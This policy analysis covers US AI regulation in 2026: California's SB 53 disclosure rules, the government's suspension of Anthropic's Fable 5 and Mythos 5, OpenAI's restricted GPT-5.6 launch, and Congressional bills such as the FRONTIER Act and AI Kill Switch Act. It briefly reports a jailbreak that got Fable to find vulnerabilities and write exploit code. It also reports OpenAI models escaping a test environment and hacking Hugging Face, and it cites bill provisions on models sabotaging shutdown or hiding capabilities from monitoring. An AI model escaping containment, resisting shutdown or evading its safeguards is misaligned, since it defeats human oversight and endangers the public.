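Disclosure requires little extra work from developers because the leading ones were already doing much of it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) found that every company policy it studied set capability thresholds, such as for help with biological weapons, and promised stronger security for models that approached them. SB 53 lets a company meet its reporting duty with the "system card" that many developers already publish alongside a new model. Developers also don't have to wait for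 approval, so a state with few experts does not delay safe models.

Officials can also learn from disclosure before they write stricter rules. After several years of incident reports, an agency would have a better idea of which tests predict real harm. The reports could also provide some of the kind of accident history that aircraft certification depends on. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, though only the legislature can adopt them.

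The third advantage of disclosure is that it gives officials less discretion. To win a case under SB 53, the attorney general must show that a company failed to publish a document, report an incident or follow its framework, or that it made a misleading statement. A judge can check most of that without deciding how dangerous a model is. Because releases don't need approval, a governor who disliked a company could not hold back its next one.

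Each advantage has a drawback. Compliance is inexpensive partly because companies choose their own risk limits. The public will learn less than the word "transparency" suggests, because developers can redact trade secrets and security details. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the state will publish only anonymous totals. Because officials have less discretion, one who sees an alarming result may have no power under these laws to act on it.

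The main objection to disclosure is that it cannot stop a dangerous release. If Larkfield followed its framework and published Kestrel's 52 percent result truthfully, SB 53 would give California no grounds to intervene. Customers might avoid the model and investors might complain, but the people most interested in the result could be those who wanted to misuse it. A later lawsuit could compensate some victims, but it would be of little use after a pandemic or against a company that could not pay.

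Defenders of disclosure can reply that evidence has to come first. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee considered this argument in 2025 and warned that waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared if capabilities suddenly advanced. The warning is persuasive for dangers that could cause great harm the first time they appear, but harms that build up gradually, such as fraud, leave time to learn from reports and tighten the rules.

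A law can also combine disclosure with a ban, as New York's original bill did. Hochul's complaint about vagueness, along with the convenience of matching California, is a better explanation for why New York dropped the ban than the staff and delays a license requires, because the ban would not have required an agency to examine every model.

### Early evidence on compliance

There is little evidence so far, because only California's law, SB 53, was in force throughout 2026. Its first official summary of incidents is due in January 2027, and no penalty under it appears to have become public.

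The best-known dispute began in February 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it treated as having high cybersecurity capability. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of releasing it without safeguards that its own framework required for such a model. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were required only if the model could also act autonomously for long periods, and that the framework's wording had been unclear. An outsider could make this accusation only because the framework was public, which counts in favor of disclosure. But the argument was about what OpenAI had meant by its own rule, and it took place after the model was already on sale.

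The compute threshold leaves a larger gap. SB 53 required no transparency reports for the 2026 Claude models that, according to Kaplan, fell below the threshold, though Anthropic usually publishes such reports anyway. The March 2024 version of SB 1047 would probably have covered the leading models through its benchmark test. Europe's lower threshold would cover any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

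## Did the US government approve models in 2026 without a licensing law?

In June 2026 the Trump administration forced Anthropic to withdraw two new models and persuaded OpenAI to limit the release of another. No law required either company to get permission before releasing a model. Ten days before the administration acted against Anthropic, Trump had signed an order that disclaimed any licensing requirement. Whether the government was licensing models anyway depends on what it ordered, what it requested, and what the companies expected to happen if they refused.

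### From "an FDA drug" to a voluntary order

The administration's interest in reviewing models grew after April, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws on its own. Anthropic shared it with about 50 organizations through a program called Project Glasswing so they could fix their software. When it wanted to add about 70 more, the White House objected on national security grounds. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, called this "a kind of ad hoc licensing process" for a single model.

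Officials then discussed several plans that are easy to confuse. On May 4, Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) described a proposal for the Pentagon to test models that federal, state and local governments used. That would have restricted government use of models, not their release. Two days later Kevin Hassett made his comparison with drug approval. He said only that the White House was "studying, possibly an executive order," according to Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). No text of an FDA-style plan became public, so he may have meant a mandatory system or been loosely describing a voluntary one. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, responded that the president was not "in the business of picking winners and losers."

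The draft order that leaked later that month made government testing voluntary. Developers could have given national security agencies access to their most advanced models for up to 90 days before release, and the National Security Agency (NSA) would have evaluated the models in secret. Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated support. Trump planned to sign the order on May 21, but he called off the ceremony while executives were traveling to it. He told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to endanger the American lead over China.

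Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks had each spoken to Trump shortly before. Sacks reportedly feared that voluntary reviews would work as a de facto license and that a later administration could make them mandatory. Görgen (2026) pointed out in *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* that the draft already contained a clause disclaiming mandatory licensing, but Sacks evidently did not think the clause would stop companies from feeling obliged to wait for a review.

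On June 2, Trump signed a revised order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which allowed at most 30 days' access instead of 90. The order gave officials 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how well models could carry out cyberattacks, and to design a voluntary framework for reviewing the most capable ones. The director of the NSA would decide which models counted as "covered frontier models." The threshold concerns only cyber capabilities, so the hypothetical Kestrel would not qualify just because it helped novices make a pathogen.

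The 30 days in the order are the period before the developer plans to give the model to "other trusted partners," whom the government helps to select. News reports usually describe them as the period before a model's release. The order does not limit how long the developer may restrict the model to those partners. If Kestrel were also skilled at hacking, Larkfield could hand it to the government on day 0, give it to partners on day 30 and open it to the public three weeks later, on day 51.

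### What the disclaimer covers

Under section 3(c) of the order, nothing in section 3 authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for the development, publication, or release of new AI models. So under the framework alone, Larkfield could decline to submit Kestrel, or submit it and release it despite a bad result.

The clause stops officials from citing section 3 as their authority for a license, but it does not forbid them from restricting a model under another law. Section 5 expressly preserves agencies' existing powers. It also provides that the order creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a developer could not sue an agency for violating section 3(c).

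The Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic soon after the order. The Center for American Progress calls this "a stark contradiction" of the order. The move contradicted the impression the order gave, but it probably did not violate the text.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which used the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos had fewer and went only to Glasswing partners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, UK AISI and private organizations helped test Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours in total before the launch.

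At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a directive to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, including those living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality immediately, so it shut off both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

The administration's stated reason was national security. Officials feared that hostile users could "jailbreak" the models, or get around their safeguards, and use them for cyberattacks. Amazon researchers had found a way to prompt Fable to identify software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit one. Sacks wrote that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the problem and that Fable would go "back into general release," as InfoQ (2026) reported.

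Anthropic replied that the finding was minor. It reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried could reproduce the one exploit, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. If these results are right, the bypass gave attackers little they did not already have. Anthropic warned that applying the same standard to every company would stop nearly all new releases, because nobody knows how to make a model immune to jailbreaks.

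Still, almost all the public evidence comes from Anthropic, which had a commercial interest in resuming sales, and the government did not publish its own assessment. Officials may also have had reason to act before they knew how serious the problem was. Anthropic had described Mythos as better at finding and exploiting flaws than all but the most skilled human experts, and only Fable's safeguards kept those abilities from the public. When someone had just found a weakness in those safeguards, a temporary block was easier to justify than a permanent one.

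The two sides negotiated for 18 days. On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first, presumably because the government knew who would be using it. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable returned the next day.

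By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that watches for dangerous requests. It blocked the technique from the Amazon report more than 99 percent of the time, but it also interrupted harmless coding work more often. The company promised government testers earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for the tests. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reported that Commerce dropped its requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests.

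### What legal power did Commerce use?

The government did not publish the directive, so outside lawyers had to guess at its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identified the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely source. That act lets the Commerce Department tell a company, by private letter, that it needs an export license for activities that may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction. The department has regularly sent such letters to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China.

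The Anthropic directive was much broader, because it applied to every foreign national and to models that had not previously been under export controls. Just Security calls its breadth unprecedented. It also seems doubtful that the law covered the directive, since the reported danger was hacking rather than weapons of mass destruction. A judge might have questioned the legal basis, but Anthropic complied and negotiated instead of suing.

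If this analysis is right, Commerce did require a license in June, but it was an export license. Anthropic could lawfully have kept serving American citizens, and the directive had the effect of a full recall only because the company could not identify them. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised developers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. A developer with such controls could keep its American customers during a similar suspension, and would have less reason to give in to the government's demands.

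Some observers suspected the directive had a political motive. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon had declared the company a "supply chain risk" earlier that year. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration official, said he could not tell whether the directive was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Others thought the company had invited the controls by advertising how dangerous its models were.

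The government's earlier treatment of OpenAI gives some support to the suspicion. GPT-5.5 was almost as capable as Mythos in tests by OpenAI and UK AISI, but by May officials had not examined OpenAI's plans for wider access as closely as Anthropic's. They gave OpenAI's next model closer scrutiny.

### GPT-5.6 and its 20 customers

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month when two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science policy, asked it to limit the release. The offices cited security concerns, and the framework for testing new models was not yet ready. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

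On June 26 OpenAI released the model to about 20 companies. It had thought it might need to stagger the release, but had not expected the government to have to approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) used milder wording, saying the company had "shared" its partners' participation with the government. Sharing a list is notification, but waiting for someone to approve the names on it is closer to applying for a license.

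OpenAI did not think GPT-5.6 reached the "critical" level of cyber capability in its own safety policy. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the model found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working exploit by itself. The company said it was accepting the limits because this was "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks." It added that the process should not become the "long-term default," because it kept the best tools from users and people defending computer systems.

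CAISI then ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On July 7 a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light" for a broad launch, which took place on July 9. A White House official rejected that description in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*. "No such permission is required or granted," the official said, adding that decisions about the timing and scope of a release "rest entirely with the companies."

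### The unpublished framework

The White House said it had completed the voluntary framework by its August 1 deadline, and on August 4 it went over the document with staff from leading AI companies. It did not release the text. The June order required secrecy for the cyber benchmarks but not for the framework. An official told Axios that the administration did not have to "broadcast" something to everyone just because it was unclassified (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

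The known details therefore come from people who attended the briefings or heard about them. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the framework covers closed models that are state of the art and present national security risks, but a source said that it did not clearly define either condition. Developers can submit a model for up to 30 days and should wait until it is nearly ready to launch. Officials from several agencies review the model while it stays in a secure environment, and even the developer's employees may have only limited access to it.

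If the reports are accurate, that last rule would restrict internal use, which a license only for public release would not cover. But it would apply only to models that developers had submitted, and only during the review.

The framework apparently exempts open-weight models, according to three people familiar with the policy cited in Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. The licensing proposals of 2023 and 2024, by contrast, were most cautious about open weights. The exemption spares developers of open models a delay, but some of them fear that customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved." It also covers the Chinese open-weight models that worry many officials.

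Secrecy is also a problem for newcomers, because a company that has not seen the framework cannot easily tell whether its next model will be covered or how long to allow for a review. According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), a coalition of groups from the left and the right asked the White House in September to publish the document. There are good reasons to keep some test questions secret, but they don't apply to the deadlines, the definitions or the procedure for disputing a result.

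The public could not learn much from the test results either. Administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing reports on its reviews while they put the June order into effect, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. In an August 3 letter published by Senator Schiff's office (2026), five Democratic senators asked the administration which laws it planned to use to restrict models, how a company could appeal, and how officials would tell an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable danger.

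### Releases from September onward

The first major releases after the framework went more smoothly. On September 1, Anthropic made Fable 5.1 generally available and limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Anthropic had chosen the same division on its own in June, so the limits on Mythos 5.1 are not evidence of a government demand.

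OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days later. Astra was the first model to reach the critical cyber level in OpenAI's safety policy, which made it more dangerous than GPT-5.6 by the company's own measure. It went first to organizations in a restricted access program, and OpenAI promised it to paying ChatGPT users "in the coming days," according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI had already slowed the release for more of its own safety testing. Altman called the government's voluntary review a "productive process" in an interview that Axios covered.

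OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra describes the company's jailbreak tests, monitoring and internal security, but mentions no government approval. Officials may have asked for changes in private, but on the public evidence, Astra went through a voluntary review and OpenAI then released it on its own terms, without a list of customers for the government to approve.

Companies did not treat every government's request alike. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic had given American organizations access to the model for testing but had declined to submit it to UK AISI. Both countries relied on the company's consent, but only the United States had recently taken Anthropic's models off the market. That may explain the difference, though Anthropic could also have been responding to American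 worries about sharing the model abroad.

There appears to be no public account of which models the government reviewed from October to early December, how long the reviews took or whether officials asked for any limits. Because the framework is secret and CAISI's reports have stopped, a company could have delayed or changed a model at the government's request without the public finding out.

### Was this licensing?

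Under true licensing, a developer cannot legally release a model until the government permits it. Licensing is de facto when developers wait for the government's consent even though no statute requires it. The events of 2026 were of more than one kind.

| Episode | Was release lawful without consent? | What the government did | Closest category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wider access to Mythos Preview, spring | Yes, as far as is known | Objected to adding organizations | De facto licensing |
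| Launch of Fable 5, June 9 | Yes | Helped to test the safeguards | Voluntary pre-release testing |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 12–30 | Not to foreign nationals | Suspended access, then restored it | Blocking power, through export controls |
| GPT-5.6, June 26 to July 9 | Yes | Asked for a limited release | De facto licensing |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | Yes | Reviewed the model before release | Voluntary pre-release testing, on the public evidence |

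The White House official was therefore right that OpenAI did not legally need permission to release GPT-5.6. But the claim that companies alone make release decisions does not fit what happened to Anthropic a few weeks earlier. Anthropic wrote that it restored Mythos 5 after the government's "approval."

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that these steps together created a licensing system, though no single one did. In its view, the export controls on Anthropic were an implicit threat to every other developer, so OpenAI's consent two weeks later was not truly voluntary. OpenAI said cooperation offered the best route to a broad release, which suggests it expected more trouble if it refused. However, OpenAI had been letting the government test its models since 2024, long before the export controls, and might have accepted a short delay anyway.

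Londoño, writing for the Cato Institute, reaches a similar conclusion and calls the arrangement "a licensing system in disguise." He argues that the Fable case shows companies will probably face retaliation if they do not submit to the tests. The case does not quite show this, because Anthropic says it had worked with the government to test Fable before the launch. It may be more worrying than he suggests, since taking part in the tests did not protect the company.

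Like Londoño, the Center for American Progress worries that the government could favor or punish particular companies. It imagines an administration secretly giving one political party early access to a powerful model before an election and denying it to the other. There is no evidence that this has happened, but the order's trusted-partner system has no published rule against it. A formal licensing agency could also abuse its power, but a rejected applicant would normally have a written decision to challenge, whereas OpenAI had only a request that the White House later described as optional.

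The two think tanks draw different conclusions. Londoño still opposes FDA-style approval. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and thinks a president may need temporary power to restrict a model, subject to disclosure and court review. On the day of the suspension, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a fair and transparent law.

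"De facto licensing" describes the GPT-5.6 release well, because the developer held back a finished model from the public until officials were satisfied. The term is less accurate for Fable, which Anthropic released without a license and the government then blocked. It has not been shown to fit the September releases. The clearest test would be for a developer to release a model after officials had asked it to wait, but no company appears to have done so since the suspension of Fable and Mythos.

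## What powers to stop a release do the 2026 bills propose?

By the autumn of 2026, members of both parties in Congress were drafting bills that would let the federal government stop a dangerous AI model. None of the bills whose main terms are public would require a developer to get permission before releasing a model. Their strength depends on what an official would have to show to stop a model, how long the order would last and when a judge would review it.

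### From the June draft to the FRONTIER Act

The Great American AI Act appears to have contained no power to halt a release. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published it as a discussion draft on June 4, two days after Trump signed his order on voluntary reviews. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) lists frontier models as the subject of only one of its four titles. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish safety frameworks, and violations could have cost up to $1 million a day, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft would also have written CAISI into law, but *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*, from Obernolte's office, describes its guidelines and standards as voluntary.

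Much of the criticism was about preemption, because the draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. ARI's president called this a "generational mistake" in Roll Call. Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, called preemption a "non-starter," according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours.

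In July the sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which did include a power to stop a model. Under the bill, Larkfield, the hypothetical developer, could release Kestrel at the same time as it posted a report on the model's risks. If Larkfield were large enough, it would also have to register with the Commerce Department, follow its own published framework and hire an auditor every year. The bill would create licenses for the outside organizations that assess the biggest developers, but not for models.

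The bill would also stop states from creating their own licenses. It bars them from imposing new duties on developers in several areas, including any requirement to get approval before releasing a model if the purpose is to reduce catastrophic risk. This preemption would be permanent, as ARI complained, whereas the June draft limited it to three years.

### How an emergency order would work

The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk." It defines a catastrophic risk much as California's SB 53 does, as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The model would have to contribute to the incident in one of a few ways, such as by providing weapons assistance that is not publicly available or by evading its developer's control.

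An order could apply to training and internal use as well as release. It could also be narrow, for example by forbidding Larkfield to let customers fine-tune Kestrel while still allowing the version on its website.

The Secretary can serve a provisional order after only a preliminary determination, and can skip advance notice if the danger is too urgent for it. If the Secretary serves the order on day 0, Larkfield has until day 10 to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. At the hearing, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence supports the order," a phrase the bill does not define. The provisional order expires by day 45.

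To keep Kestrel off the market after that, the Secretary must issue a final order, with written findings, before the provisional one expires. A final order lasts 90 days, so one issued on day 45 would run until day 135. The Secretary can renew it for 90 days at a time, any number of times, but must make a new finding for each renewal.

Larkfield could not normally challenge the provisional order in court until the Secretary issued a final one, unless it argued that the law was unconstitutional. The federal district court in Washington would then hear the case, and could overturn the order if it was arbitrary or unlawful. Violations would carry civil penalties of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who willfully broke an order could go to prison for up to 10 years.

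Section 8 would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Had the bill been law in June, Anthropic could have argued that the export controls on Fable 5 were unenforceable. The administration might have replied that it was acting on other grounds, such as ordinary export policy, and the clause would not have settled that dispute.

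The emergency power would cover only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which is a serious gap. The new Under Secretary who would write the rules could raise that threshold but not lower it. The 2026 Claude models that, according to Kaplan, fell below the threshold would therefore have been outside both the emergency power and the clause that protects developers from other kinds of federal order.

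### The kill switch bill

In July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, one of them unreleased, had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), this happened during an internal evaluation in which OpenAI had prompted the models to attempt advanced attacks. A license covering only public release would not have applied to that evaluation.

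Days later Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown or lesser limits in an emergency. The Homeland Security secretary would first consult the Commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

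The reportable incidents listed in Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* have a much lower threshold of harm than the FRONTIER Act's catastrophic risks. They include unintended conduct that kills 10 people or does $100 million in damage. They also include a model sabotaging a shutdown or hiding a capability from monitoring, even if no one is hurt.

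The bill covers a company only if it earns at least $500 million a year from a model that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. A well-funded laboratory with no product would apparently be exempt, no matter how dangerous its internal model was. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders have no revenue test. Press accounts of the Kill Switch Act mention neither a time limit on shutdown orders nor a way to challenge them in court.

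### The Senate talks and a second House plan

Republican Senate majority leader John Thune was negotiating a bill with Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. They had published no text by mid-September, so the known terms, summarized in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), come from Reuters' interviews with aides and others familiar with the talks. Developers would have a duty of care to design products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block certain models it judged unsafe, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws.

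The senators had not settled how much power the government would have or who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted to require developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models. Depending on the wording, that could mean anything from sharing results to waiting for an official's agreement, which would come close to a license.

The SAFE AI Act, a separate House plan, is also at an early stage. Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline of it on November 19 (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The outline does not settle the legal wording that a power to stop a model would depend on.

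### What the companies proposed

OpenAI's June plan would have required government testing of models, but the Institute for Security and Technology notes that CAISI, the testing agency, could not have blocked a release, and that a developer could have gone ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. An understaffed CAISI would therefore have delayed releases without necessarily learning anything about the models.

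In October, Politico published a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* puts the threshold at 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and adds that the Commerce Department would in effect have been the only agency able to stop a model.

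Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that Anthropic's draft bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might even have made it legally harder to prevent a dangerous release. Commerce used export controls in June to stop Fable 5 with a letter, whereas under Anthropic's draft it would have had to persuade a judge first. Anthropic called the draft's wording on state laws "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

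The following month, in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei asked for considerably more, including mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and a government power to block risky training. He also suggested that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. None of the bills described here has such a wait. It would give officials time to decide whether to use their blocking power, though it would not be a license if it expired without requiring their approval.

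On November 30 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. To pass each limit, a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. This is closer to an approval requirement than anything in the bills, because the burden of proof would be on the developer, and an inconclusive result would mean staying below the limit. But the companies would agree on the limits among themselves. If Congress assigned an agency to judge the safeguards, the proposal would become a licensing system that applied only at certain levels of capability.

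| Proposal | Release without permission? | Who could stop a model? | On what showing? | For how long? | Court review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June discussion draft | Yes | Apparently nobody | None | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Yes, with a published report | Secretary of Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk | Up to 45 days, then renewable 90-day periods | Normally only after a final order |
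| AI Kill Switch Act, from summaries and press reports | Yes | Secretary of Homeland Security | An emergency, such as loss of control | No limit reported | None reported |
| Senate talks, from press reports | Probably | The government; agency not settled | That the model is unsafe | Not reported | Yes, in federal court |
| OpenAI's June plan | Yes, after testing or a missed deadline | Nobody | None | Until the testing deadline | Not applicable |
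| Anthropic's leaked draft, from press reports | Yes | A court, at the government's request | Imminent catastrophic risk | Not reported | Before any block |

### Why opponents of licensing might accept a blocking power

In May 2025 Cruz invited Altman to condemn "heavy-handed" prior approval, and by September 2026 he was negotiating a bill that would let the government block a release. He could support such a bill without changing his mind about prior approval. He said the talks concerned catastrophic risks from biological or nuclear threats, so most models would never be affected.

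In the earlier example of 200 models, 10 of them dangerous, developers would wait 18,000 days in total if a licensing agency took 90 days over each model, and 95 percent of that time would go to safe models. If an agency with a blocking power instead ran the same test and issued 45-day orders against the 27 models it flagged, the total delay would be 1,215 days, of which 855 would fall on safe models.

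The drawback of this saving is that an agency with only a blocking power has to get its results before the release, while a licensing agency can take its time because nothing goes on sale until it decides. If the agency with only a blocking power learned of just half of the flagged models in time, it would probably stop about 4 dangerous models instead of 8.

A blocking power also answers some of the complaints that licensing entrenches incumbents, since a startup would not have to pay for an application or wait in a queue. It looks safer in court too, because the government has to justify each restriction. But the FRONTIER Act loses part of that advantage because most developers could not go to court until the final order. If a judge treated a model's release as protected speech, a delay of up to 45 days would be hard to reconcile with the prompt judicial decision that *Freedman v. Maryland*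 required for film censorship.

ARI objects that the FRONTIER Act leaves the first decision about a dangerous model to the developer, which has a strong incentive to release it. Under the bill, outside assessors apply the standard that a model's expected benefits should outweigh its catastrophic risk. A developer might sincerely count the benefits to its own customers in full but underestimate a danger that would fall mostly on other people.

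### Could the government act in time?

One objection to a blocking power is that officials would have to act quickly, on incomplete evidence, and make the case themselves. This objection is strong against Anthropic's leaked draft, which would have required officials to convince a court before they could stop anything. It is weaker against the FRONTIER Act, which allows a provisional order before a technical assessment is finished. The order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it, and the government then has several weeks to gather evidence.

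The burden of proof is also lighter than the word "imminent" suggests. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk," so the Secretary could argue that only the risk has to be present, even if a disaster is not close. The Secretary could call Kestrel's 52 percent result a present risk, even with no known attacker. Larkfield would reply that "imminent" must mean more than that, and that much of Kestrel's help was already available online. Under *Loper Bright*, a judge would decide what the definition means and would not have to accept the Secretary's reading.

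Officials' biggest problem would be finding out about the danger. Larkfield could publish its risk report on the day of the release, and the bill does not require government testers to see the model before then. Outside assessors would have to warn the Secretary within 72 hours of identifying an imminent catastrophic risk, but only the very largest developers would need an assessor. Those developers would have up to a year to hire one after Commerce first licensed an assessor with room for new clients, and Commerce would have 180 days to write the licensing rules. For perhaps the first 18 months, the government would rely mainly on voluntary testing, incident reports and whistleblowers. An order issued the day after Larkfield published Kestrel's weights would come too late.

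*Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on LessWrong, notes that three of the four kinds of incident a developer must report require no harm. If someone stole Kestrel's weights, Larkfield would have to tell Commerce within 72 hours, but officials could not issue an emergency order unless they showed that the theft created an imminent catastrophic risk.

Staffing could also slow them down. Another post, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, notes that a single line in the definitions establishes the Under Secretary who would write the rules, license the assessors and read the reports. The July text authorizes no money for this work beyond fees to cover registration.

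The features that would let the government act in time would also make the power easier to misuse. The Fable 5 suspension lasted 18 days, so under the FRONTIER Act it could have begun and ended as a provisional order, before Anthropic could bring an ordinary challenge in court. The Secretary would appoint the hearing officer and would not have to publish the order. Congress would get a copy within three days, which is more than it was entitled to in June. A right to ask a judge for a quick preliminary ruling would reduce the risk of misuse without requiring the government to win in court before acting.

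### A push for votes, then an election

In September, several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly that their companies' products could threaten human existence. Hawley and Blumenthal asked congressional leaders for a vote on S.2938, their bill to make developers submit models for Energy Department tests. "Industry-led evaluations are not enough," they wrote in a letter quoted in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). On September 16, the House sponsors also urged House leaders to act immediately (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026).

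House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, signaled that the House would not act before a six-week recess that ended after Election Day. He said Congress should "not smother American innovation." President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity a "HOAX." His administration had blocked two models on security grounds three months earlier, so he was opposing new regulation while keeping an informal power that the FRONTIER Act's exclusivity clause would have partly removed.

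Committees also made little progress. Cruz canceled a Senate committee session on AI legislation before the August recess, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety. Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat in the House, wanted a committee to take up the FRONTIER Act in September and add rules on containing models during tests. LegiScan's *US HB9925* still listed the bill as pending before the Energy and Commerce Committee in September.

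Democrats then won both houses in the November elections and will take control in January 2027, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI*. Lieu had already privately proposed creating a bipartisan select committee on AI if his party won the House. On November 19, Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act and said the full text would follow, according to Targeted News Service's *Trahan Releases Updated FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section* (2026).

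By early December, neither chamber appeared to have voted on any of these bills. Any that do not pass before the current Congress ends on January 3 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. A new bill would probably need 60 votes in the Senate, and then either Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses to override his veto.
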